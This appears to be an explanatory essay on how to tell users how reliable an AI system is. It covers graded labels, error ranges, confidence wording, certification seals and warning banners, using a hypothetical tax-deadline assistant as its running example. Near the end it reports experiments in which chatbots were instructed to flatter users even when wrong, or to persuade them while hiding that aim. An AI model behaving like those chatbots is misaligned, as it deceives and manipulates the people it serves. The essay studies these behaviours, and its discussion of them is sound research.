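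As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above A instead of making A harder to earn. From 2012, minimum standards for ordinary fridges excluded anything below A+, so A+ was the lowest class that manufacturers could still put on the market, although people who remembered school marks would have taken it for an excellent grade. In a 2012 paper, Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen reported an experiment in which the extra classes made energy efficiency matter less, and price matter more, when German consumers chose between products. In 2021 the EU went back to A to G for several kinds of appliance and left the A class almost empty to allow for progress. An appliance that had been A+++ could then become a B or a C without using any more electricity.

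AI models improve much faster than fridges, so within a year or two a fixed scale would have too many of them in the top grades. AILuminate avoids this by grading against a reference that MLCommons expects to get safer over time, but this means that the meaning of each grade changes too. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses are violations. If the reference's rate is also 1%, the chatbot is "Good". If the reference later improves to 0.4%, the same chatbot becomes "Fair". Someone who compares an old "Good" with a new "Fair" may pick the wrong system. Printing the year and the number of violations beside the grade would prevent most such mistakes, and the numbers would stay comparable as long as the test stayed the same.

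There is little evidence about how people read AI labels modelled on the energy label. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people about labels that rated two image-recognition models on qualities such as accuracy and energy use. One compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine and called it "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Another liked being able to reach a decision at once. The energy ratings made people pay more attention to sustainability. The interviews also revealed some misunderstandings.

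By their own assessment, Fischer and colleagues' 16 participants included one beginner with a general idea of AI, four people who had used AI services, eight who had built simple models and three experts. Nobody applied from the category for people with no understanding of AI. The participants had answered a public call about AI labels, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers. The results are a fair guide to what practitioners like about labels and what confuses them. They don't show what share of ordinary users would read a label correctly, which matters because a quick decision is an advantage only if the person has understood what the label covers.

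### Layers and chatbot explanations

Fischer and colleagues suggest labels that users can adapt to their needs. ImpactBench already offers something similar, with three views: the nutrition label for one model, a comparison of models by subject, and the individual measures with their scenarios. Information about the deadline assistant could also come in three layers. The first would be the advice for each form, such as "Check this date on the form's own page", the second the facts box, and the third the full technical record.

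Layers let a charity adviser find the detail she needs without making everyone else read it. But many people will read only the first layer, so it has to be safe to use alone. Any limit that should change what somebody does, such as "not tested on forms introduced since March", has to appear there. The layers can also become inconsistent. If the office switches to a new language model and updates the technical record but not the first line, most readers will rely on out-of-date information. Producing all three layers from one record would avoid that.

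A chatbot could explain the certificate to each person. It could answer the woman in her own language, or work out how many wrong dates the charity adviser should expect in a year. But it could also introduce errors that are not in the certificate. If the woman asked "Is my date right?", it might answer "Yes, the assistant is 98% accurate", which is the mistake that the fourth question tests for. If the office also used its assistant to explain the certificate, the software that gave her a wrong date could then reassure her that the date was right.

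Whether the explanations do more good than harm depends on how many people misread the certificate without them. Suppose 10,000 people read it and 30%, or 3,000, misunderstand something important. If a chatbot helped most of those 3,000 but misled 2% of all readers, or 200 people, the office might well accept that. If a clearer text had already cut misunderstanding to 3%, or 300 people, the same chatbot could do nearly as much harm as good. The office can test this by giving one random group the text alone and another the text with the chatbot, then asking both groups the five questions.

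Before that, the office should put those questions to the chatbot itself, in several hundred different wordings. If 300 independent answers contained no mistake, the error rate would probably be below about 1%. The office should also keep the original text on the screen so that people can compare it with the explanation. It should have the chatbot refuse to judge whether a particular date is right.

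### "98% accurate" in plain words

The office can replace its label with a few sentences that cover all five questions and need no chatbot to explain them. They leave out the range of 1.0% to 3.5%, which is harder to put into words. The version beside the woman's tax appeal could read:

> This assistant sometimes gives a wrong date. In March 2026 we tested it on 600 questions people had typed in February and compared its answers with the official calendar. It gave a wrong date for 12, or 2 in every 100. Your date could be wrong, so it's worth checking it on the form's own page before you rely on it. We have not tested follow-up questions or forms introduced since March.

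## Telling non-experts how uncertain a certificate is

The plain version of the office's certificate leaves out the range of 1.0% to 3.5%, so a reader could take "2 in every 100" as exact. Printing the range would correct that, but the woman with the appeal has other reasons to be unsure:

| Uncertainty | Her question | What the office can tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Is my date one of the wrong ones? | About 2 dates in 100 are wrong |
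| Sampling | Is 2 in 100 the true rate? | It could be anything from 1.0 to 3.5 in 100 |
| Quality of evidence | Were the test questions like mine? | Where the questions came from and what they left out |
| Change | Is this still the assistant you tested? | The date and version of the test |

Of her doubts, only sampling error has a standard calculation for how far off the 2% could be. A bigger test would narrow that range but wouldn't reduce her other doubts.

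*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) calls uncertainty about a number "direct" and uncertainty about the evidence behind it "indirect". People usually express direct uncertainty as a range and indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats, sometimes condensed into a grade. The paper also separates uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty due to chance. The woman can reduce even the uncertainty in the first row by looking up her date, which is already on the screen.

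### An AI's confidence in one answer

The assistant might add "I'm fairly sure" to the date it gives her. The office would have to test that phrase like the rest of the output, by counting how often dates given with it are right. The 98% figure is an average over many questions, so it can't show whether the assistant expresses doubt about the answers that are wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence people inferred from the models' wording. They measured internal confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers. Then they showed 301 people in the US questions with the model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

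People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' normal explanations were more confident in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

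The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better results might well overestimate a model on such a set. The poor discrimination is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because the models' internal numbers contained useful information that the text did not convey.

In a further experiment, the explanations opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth. They selected these cases from existing responses and did not test a model that chose its own phrases. People's own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they knew too little to correct the model. The woman is better placed, because a justified "I am not sure" would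 send her to the form's page.

More recent results suggest that models still don't hedge in the right places. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but unhedged answers were still wrong too often for readers to rely on them. Some of the questions left out necessary context, much as a user might ask for "the deadline" without naming a form. Models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and first stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing in only 27 of them.

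Models may also give the least information about uncertainty to the people who need it most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

Putting a number beside each answer doesn't solve the problem, because people interpret the number differently. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

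The team then showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. People who saw a confidence indicator rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The same group rated correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. Neither the indicator nor the answer's correctness made much difference to the ratings. Participants saw only a single screenshot and had nothing at stake, so people may pay more attention to the indicators when they have a decision to make.

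### What a range does to trust

An issuer may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust the whole certificate. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, people read a number about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only the number. Another also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" for an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

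Combining the four experiments gives these effects, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone:

| | Number with a range | Number with a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 higher | 0.88 higher |
| Trust in the number | 0.15 lower | 0.55 lower |
| Trust in the source | No clear effect | 0.21 lower |

An issuer who gives a range therefore loses little trust, and people can reasonably trust the number somewhat less if they had taken it as exact. The verbal statement reduced trust more and gave less information, perhaps because readers couldn't tell how large the uncertainty was.

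The format also mattered. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect, even on how certain people thought the number was. In one experiment, trust in the number fell significantly when people saw a range alone or a "±" figure, but not when they saw a figure followed by a range. The office should therefore write "2 in every 100 (range between 1.0 and 3.5)".

The team also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted the number and the statisticians just as much.

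Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The text said that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and one version added a range of 10% to 34%. Even this wide range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.26 for a verbal statement of uncertainty. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source, while the verbal statement lowered it slightly. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, only the verbal statement lowered trust in the number, and neither format affected trust in the source. This held for forecasts as well as current figures, which matters for certificates because people use them to predict future answers.

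These experiments measured trust, which is different from understanding. In one of them, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and this didn't change how uncertain people rated the number. People noticed the range but didn't seem to judge its size. Readers of AI certificates might therefore treat a range of 1.5% to 2.6%, from a test of 3,000 questions, much like a range of 0.05% to 10.6%, from a test of 50. A certificate needs to explain whether its range is wide enough to matter.

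### How people read "very likely"

The office could avoid numbers by writing that a date is "very likely" to be right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives such phrases official definitions. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "likely" means at least 66%.

Readers don't follow the official definitions of probability phrases. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), people read sentences from an IPCC report and said what probability each phrase expressed. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings even when they had the definitions to hand. A larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, covered 24 countries and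 17 languages. Readers tended to interpret the phrases as closer to 50% than their official meanings. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that people's readings of different phrases overlapped a great deal and that some people put the phrases in the wrong order.

Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, reports that printing numbers beside phrases such as "likely" considerably improved communication. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors give a narrower range where the evidence supports it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)".

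N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need to change the existing descriptions. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and hadn't seriously objected. But the lack of serious objections doesn't show that they understood, because people who misread a phrase have no reason to object to it.

Writers can disagree about words such as "likely" as much as readers do. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when talking about avalanches. One forecaster took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Organisations also define the word differently; according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the IPCC uses "likely" for 66% to 100% and NATO uses it for 60% to 90%.

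A range such as 1.0% to 3.5% shows the reader how imprecise the figure is and avoids the false precision of "2.00%". *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organisations express probabilities in words to avoid false precision, which is a good reason not to write "2.00%" but doesn't rule out a range.

"Very likely right" would be too vague for the woman even if she knew the IPCC's definition. It allows any error rate from 0% to 10%, so she couldn't decide from it whether to use the date, check it or ring the office.

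### Showing uncertainty with dots

Some uncertain quantities are easier to draw than to describe. In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed a display called a quantile dotplot for people waiting for a bus. The software estimates how likely the bus is to arrive at each time, then draws, say, 20 dots along a time axis. Each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, so the dots pile up where an arrival is most likely. *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, from the charting software Vega, explains that someone willing to miss the bus 2 times in 20 can count two dots from the left and get to the stop by the time the second dot marks.

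Kay and colleagues compared dotplots with density plots, smooth curves that are higher where an arrival is more likely. People's estimates of probabilities varied about 1.15 times less with dotplots, a modest improvement. In a later experiment, reported in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), people decided when to catch a bus and had an incentive to choose well. Some saw no information about uncertainty, while others saw the uncertainty described in text or shown in a picture. Dotplots led to better decisions.

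The woman's date is either right or wrong, so a row of possible outcomes would tell her nothing that "2 in every 100" doesn't. A dotplot would suit the wait on the office's phone line much better. With 20 dots turned on their side, it might look like this:

| Wait on the phone | Each dot is 1 call in 20 |
|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | ●●● |
| 10 to 20 minutes | ●●●●●●● |
| 20 to 30 minutes | ●●●●●● |
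| 30 to 40 minutes | ●●● |
| Over 40 minutes | ● |

If she has half an hour before work, she can count the four dots beyond 30 minutes and see that she has a one-in-five chance of having to hang up. She couldn't work that out from "usually about 20 minutes".

The office could also draw dots for the error rate, spread between about 1% and 3.5%, but a printed range is simpler. With the dots, readers would have to think about the probability of a probability. The office would also need an extra assumption to place them, because a confidence interval doesn't show how likely each rate within it is.

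### Rating the evidence separately from the result

None of these formats covers the quality of the evidence. In medicine, experts who write treatment guidelines report this with a well-established system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate their certainty about a result as high, moderate, low or very low. This rating is separate from the size of the effect, so a drug might appear to halve the risk of a stroke even though the evidence is rated as low certainty.

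In GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons, each of which has an equivalent for the deadline assistant:

| Reason to lower the rating | Question about the office's test | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the marking be wrong? | Little risk, since staff compared dates with the official calendar |
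| Inconsistency | Do several tests disagree? | Unknown, because there is only one |
| Indirectness | Do the questions, users or software differ from the reader's case? | Not for a single question on an older form, but yes for follow-up questions and new forms |
| Imprecision | Is the range too wide to support a decision? | Not for the woman, who should check anywhere between 1.0% and 3.5% |
| Publication bias | Could unfavourable tests be missing? | Possibly, unless the office announces its tests in advance |

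A fair rating for the woman's question might be moderate, because the test was relevant and well marked but nobody has repeated it. For a form introduced in June, the rating would be very low. The measured error rate is 2% in both cases, but the ratings show how far each reader can rely on it.

GRADE doesn't transfer perfectly to AI certificates. Its starting levels are for studies that compare treatments, so they don't suit a simple error rate. The office can also replace its language model overnight, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Suspending the rating until someone repeats the test would be clearer than treating such a change as indirectness. A reader could also take the label "low" beside "2 in every 100" to mean a low error rate. Writing "We are not very sure of this figure" instead would avoid that.

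It is unclear how much such warnings help. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. They varied the introduction to the system, and one version warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. Compared with a minimal introduction, this warning affected how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, but only on some measures. Showing examples of confident or unconfident predictions had little effect. People's trust also did not become better matched to the system's performance as they worked through the 15 cases.

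Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in the predictions matched performance, and the introduction explained about 3%. But the AI was right more often on some sets than on others, and most of the calibration measures compared trust with those rates. Someone who trusted the AI equally on every set would therefore seem better calibrated on some sets than on others. For the trust ratings themselves, the gap was much smaller, with the set of cases explaining 6.4% of the variation and the introduction 5.4%.

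### Confusion and hedging

Some evidence suggests that ranges confuse people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes small focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths. A confidence interval confused the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information, while the more-educated groups were more accepting of it. The review also covers studies of official risk estimates in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

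The later experiments are far larger, and they show that ranges do little harm to trust on average, though a minority could still react badly, as the review suggests. The experiments do little to ease the worry that ranges confuse people, since participants didn't respond to the width of a range. Leaving the range out would make the certificate easier to read, but readers would then think they knew the error rate exactly. It is better to keep the range and explain what it means for the decision.

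The other worry is that stating uncertainty gives issuers an excuse. "Answers may contain mistakes" is true whether an assistant is wrong once in 10,000 answers or half the time, so no later test can contradict it. The experiments suggest that soft wording such as "estimated" doesn't make readers more cautious, so it can protect an issuer from blame without helping readers.

A numerical range makes it harder for an issuer to be evasive. If the office publishes 1.0% to 3.5% and an outside tester then finds that 8% of similar questions get wrong dates, the office has to explain the difference. An issuer could still run a tiny test and publish a uselessly wide range, or give a low rating only to evidence it dislikes. Readers can detect the tiny test if the certificate gives the number of questions, and the selective rating if the issuer fixes its reasons for lowering a rating before it sees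 the results.

### Could the range change the choice?

Readers mainly need to know whether the uncertainty affects what they should do. The office can work this out by comparing its range with the error rates at which its advice would change. For three people with different stakes or different ways to check, the certificate could say:

| Reader | Where the advice changes | What to print |
|---|---|---|
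| Woman with the appeal, who can check the form's page | 0.56% and 6.7% | "The true rate could be half our figure or nearly double. Either way, check your date." |
| Driver renewing a parking permit | 11.1% | "The true rate could be nearly double our figure. You still don't need to check." |
| Someone with 400 euros at stake who can only check by phone | 1.2% | "Our test can't settle whether you need to ring. Ringing is the safer choice." |

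In the last case the range includes the point where the advice changes, but the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If the assistant's error rate is *p*, trusting it instead of ringing gains this person an average of 5 − 405*p* euros, because a right date saves 5 euros while a wrong one costs 400 euros and saves nothing. On average, ringing loses about 95 cents if the true rate is 1.0%, while trusting the assistant loses about 9.20 euros if it is 3.5%. So the office can still give useful advice while admitting that it doesn't know the true rate.

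The same comparison helps with uncertainties that are hard to quantify. Nobody can calculate how much worse the assistant will do on unfamiliar questions or after an update, but the office can work out how much worse it would have to do before the advice changed. The driver could skip the check unless the error rate rose to more than five times the measured 2%. Checking would remain the woman's best choice unless the rate more than tripled. If the assistant improved greatly, a needless check would waste only 2 euros' worth of her time.

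Because the advice depends on the stakes, the certificate should state the stakes it assumes and give the range for readers who want to do the calculation themselves.

### Three wordings of one result

The office could report its 12 errors in 600 questions in any of these ways:

1. "The assistant is very likely to be right, but there is some uncertainty."
2. "98% accurate (95% confidence interval: 96.5% to 99.0%)."
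3. "In March 2026 the assistant gave a wrong date for 12 of 600 questions that people had typed in February, or 2 in every 100 (range between 1.0 and 3.5). Anywhere in that range, it is worth checking your date if missing the deadline would cost you about 400 euros. We did not test follow-up questions or forms introduced since March. We will remove this notice if the assistant changes before we test it again."

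The woman can learn from wording 1 that her date could be wrong, but not how often that happens or what to do about it. Readers will interpret "very likely" as very different probabilities, and admitting "some uncertainty" may reduce trust in the office more than giving a range would.

Wording 2 is exact about sampling and suits a statistician, but it omits where the questions came from, what the test left out and whether the assistant has changed since. A reader without statistical training also has to interpret four percentages, and may mistake 95% for the chance that her own date is right.

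Wording 3 covers chance, sampling, the quality of the evidence and change, and includes advice on what she should do. It is much longer, so some people will read only the start, and the advice should come first if space is short. It also leaves out the range's 95% confidence level and the advice's assumption of a quick check that catches nine errors in ten. Those details belong in the technical version.

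## Whether certificates change trust and use

The woman with the appeal could fully understand the office's longest notice and still put the date in her calendar without checking it. Someone else might read about the 12 errors and never use the assistant again, even for a parking permit. Both might pass a comprehension test, but the notice would not have helped them judge when to rely on the assistant.

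### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches a system's performance. Overtrust is more trust than that performance justifies and leads to misuse, such as relying on dates that are often wrong. Undertrust is less trust than the system deserves and leads to disuse, such as waiting 20 minutes on the phone for a date that the assistant gets right. Ventura and colleagues explain that this is why researchers who study automation aim for appropriate reliance rather than higher trust.

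A certificate therefore succeeds if people rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. Let *G* be the share of people who rely on a good system and *B* the share who rely on a bad one, with a subscript 1 for people who saw certificates and 0 for people who didn't. The certificates have helped people tell the two apart if this number is above zero:

(*G*₁ − *B*₁) − (*G*₀ − *B*₀)

Suppose one assistant gets 2% of dates wrong and another gets 20% wrong. On the woman's costs, using the first with a check gains her 2.10 euros per question compared with ringing the office, while using the second loses her 6 euros. If equal numbers of people meet each assistant, their average loss per question depends on what they see beside the question box:

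| What people see | Use the good assistant | Use the bad assistant | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0.98 euros |
| The same badge on both | 70% | 70% | 1.37 euros |
| The same warning on both | 30% | 30% | 0.59 euros |
| Each assistant's own error rate | 70% | 30% | 0.17 euros |

The badge raises trust and leaves people worse off. The warning saves them money, but only because the bad assistant does so much harm. The warning also drives some people away from the good assistant.

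Real attempts to reduce overtrust can have the same weakness as that warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a test of three ways to stop people relying too much on language models. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after relying on the model badly. In another experiment the paper cites, adding explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

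Asking people how much they trust a system isn't enough to tell whether they will use it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed little trust in AI, and mentioned invented facts and weak mathematics. They relied on it anyway, because it was always available and they could ask it questions anonymously. They turned to human experts less often than to AI, even though they trusted the experts more.

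### Seals and trust

Most research on AI seals has measured trust, and several experiments found that a seal raises it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), 302 people in Switzerland rated their trust in AI systems for tasks such as screening job applicants or recommending music, then rated it again after learning that the systems had earned a certification label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. No comparison group gave two ratings without seeing a label, so some of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

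The label was a real one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability (such as keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users, but not how often an AI system gives the right answer. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed this and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% would rather use an AI system that had the label, but only 55% agreed that it dealt with their concerns.

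*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the first, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. Those who saw a certification label rated their willingness to use such systems 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, a label that also named seven European requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain label did, even though it gave no test results to show how well MyJob worked.

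The third experiment showed that a label on one system can make another seem less competent. Participants rated two systems, and the second never had a label. People who had just seen a certified system rated the second one's competence at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among people who hadn't. All participants read that the second system "has not received a certification label", so the effect may be smaller for a product that simply shows no label.

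*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested graded labels in traffic-light colours on imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. The higher the grade, the more the 100 participants trusted the product and wanted to use it, and the more they thought it was worth. They judged products with no label much like those with a middle grade, which gives the maker of a poor product a reason to avoid grading.

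Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. People who rely on the issuer in this way will trust the right systems only if the issuer is careful. Participants had the most trouble understanding seals for formal verification, or mathematical proof, even though verification was what they wanted most.

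Tausch and colleagues tested how such a proof affects investment decisions. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting 100,000 euros (the paper's abstract gives 10,000 by mistake) and decide how much an adviser should invest. Three groups had a robo-adviser called FinBot, and the fourth had a human adviser.

| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
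| FinBot, no assurance | 51,673 euros | 50,000 euros | 3.16 |
| FinBot, certified by an outside body | 54,454 euros | 50,000 euros | 3.06 |
| FinBot, mathematically verified | 56,020 euros | 65,000 euros | 3.04 |
| Certified human adviser | 59,696 euros | 62,500 euros | 3.27 |

The differences between the three FinBots were small enough to be due to chance, despite the 15,000-euro gap between the medians. People favoured certain round numbers, and a median can jump a long way when many answers cluster at a few values. The proof did make people feel they better understood how FinBot worked and what its limits were, even though the study material barely explained what formal verification is.

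Differences in wording may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. People who saw MyJob's label read that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. People who got the certified FinBot read that the certificate didn't ensure that the system worked correctly, so they had good reason not to trust it more. Tausch and colleagues also mention a "trust tipping point", the idea that a seal raises trust in something people doubt but adds little if they already trust it. This fits the Swiss survey, where trust rose most for the high-stakes systems that people had doubted most, but not the third MyJob experiment, where the label worked about equally well for high and low stakes.

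Even the positive results can't show that seals calibrate trust. Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer all used imaginary systems, and the systems with better labels were no better than the others. Tausch and colleagues later told people whether their investment had made or lost money, but chose the outcome at random, regardless of FinBot's certificate. These studies show that people respond to a seal, and in Pfeuffer's case to its grade, but people would have responded the same way if the seals had been on the wrong products.

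### An experiment with good and bad systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information helps people tell good AI systems from bad ones. Each of the 330 participants made 30 yes-or-no decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned a small bonus for every right answer and found out after each decision whether it was right. The software then replaced all ten systems, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

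Depending on the group, 3, 6 or 9 of the ten systems were bad, and the researchers didn't tell people how many. They also varied what people could see:

- With no disclosure, people saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they saw each system's accuracy in tests.
- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which gave away the good ones.

The accuracy figure was correct, but it covered only performance in tests. A third of the bad systems also had high figures but then failed in use, as a medical model can when a new hospital starts using it.

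The table compares what people did with how much the figures could help, which can be calculated from the systems' accuracy. For the share of decisions handed over, it combines the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure, which didn't differ significantly.

| | 3 bad of 10 | 6 bad of 10 | 9 bad of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system picked at random is right | 68% | 45% | 23% |
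| Chance that one with a high accuracy figure is right | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Decisions that people handed over | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Extra right answers per ten decisions with partial disclosure | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With 6 bad systems, people would therefore do worse if they handed over decisions blindly, but better if they handed them to a system with a high figure.

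Partial disclosure didn't change how often people used AI, but they chose bad systems significantly less often in all three pools, so they must have handed more decisions to good ones.

It helped least in the worst pool, where six systems had low figures and four had high ones. People knew that a third of bad systems get a high figure, so they could have worked out that six low figures meant nine bad systems, and that only one of the four systems with high figures was good. Their best choice was therefore to ignore the AI altogether, but they still handed over about a third of their decisions. The figures showed which systems were better, but people had to calculate for themselves that even those weren't good enough. An issuer can do this calculation and print the result.

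The researchers tested full disclosure only in the worst pool, with 30 people. They almost always avoided the bad systems and got about three more of every ten decisions right than people with no disclosure. But they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was good and it was right 90% of the time. They earned an average of 147 fewer coins than they would have by handing over every decision, equivalent to about five right answers out of 30.

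Full disclosure greatly improved how people delegated decisions, though a good deal of undertrust remained. In the same pool without disclosure, people handed over roughly a third of their decisions, nine in ten of them to bad systems. Good systems therefore handled about 3% of all decisions and bad ones about 30%. With full disclosure, good systems handled 57.7% and bad ones almost none.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but didn't test these explanations. If people wanted to stay in control, they gave up some of the lost coins for something they valued. People who were more familiar with a task also handed over fewer decisions.

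A system that is right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin toss. Few real products are that bad, so avoiding the worst one will usually matter less than it did here. Participants also had to either trust an AI system completely or do without it. They couldn't use an answer and check it, as the woman with the appeal can.

### Warnings on chatbots

A warning is a short certificate with an unfavourable conclusion. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner stayed above the conversation throughout,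 except in a control group that had none. It took one of three forms:

- a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human;
- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the same warning, with a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings didn't significantly change how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. People felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a warning.

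The gap between people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as the 0.11 by which they reduced trust in the chatbot's performance. Only one of these results was statistically significant, but they are too close to show that warnings affect opinions and not behaviour. The safer conclusion is that both effects were small. Everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would have lowered trust in a balanced one just as much.

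A different kind of warning had a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Its instructions were to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that it was doing so. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label plus a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

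| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. Nearly everyone in the group without a label also knew that they were talking to AI, so the label gave people no new information. This matters because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The instructions did give people new information, and those who saw them argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative.

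Halving the shift isn't necessarily a success, because the experiment didn't compare sound arguments with misleading ones, and people may have discounted good evidence along with bad. Participants also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, which could discourage honest organisations from disclosing their aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may fade as people get used to such cards, and that it depends on the organisation describing its instructions truthfully.

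### Why some warnings work better

In both experiments, people gained nothing from a reminder that a chatbot is AI. Some people probably learned something new from the sycophancy warning, but it was vague. It described what the chatbot "may" do, and readers could easily think this happened to other people. The persuasion card described what the chatbot was going to do in that conversation, including which side it would argue for.

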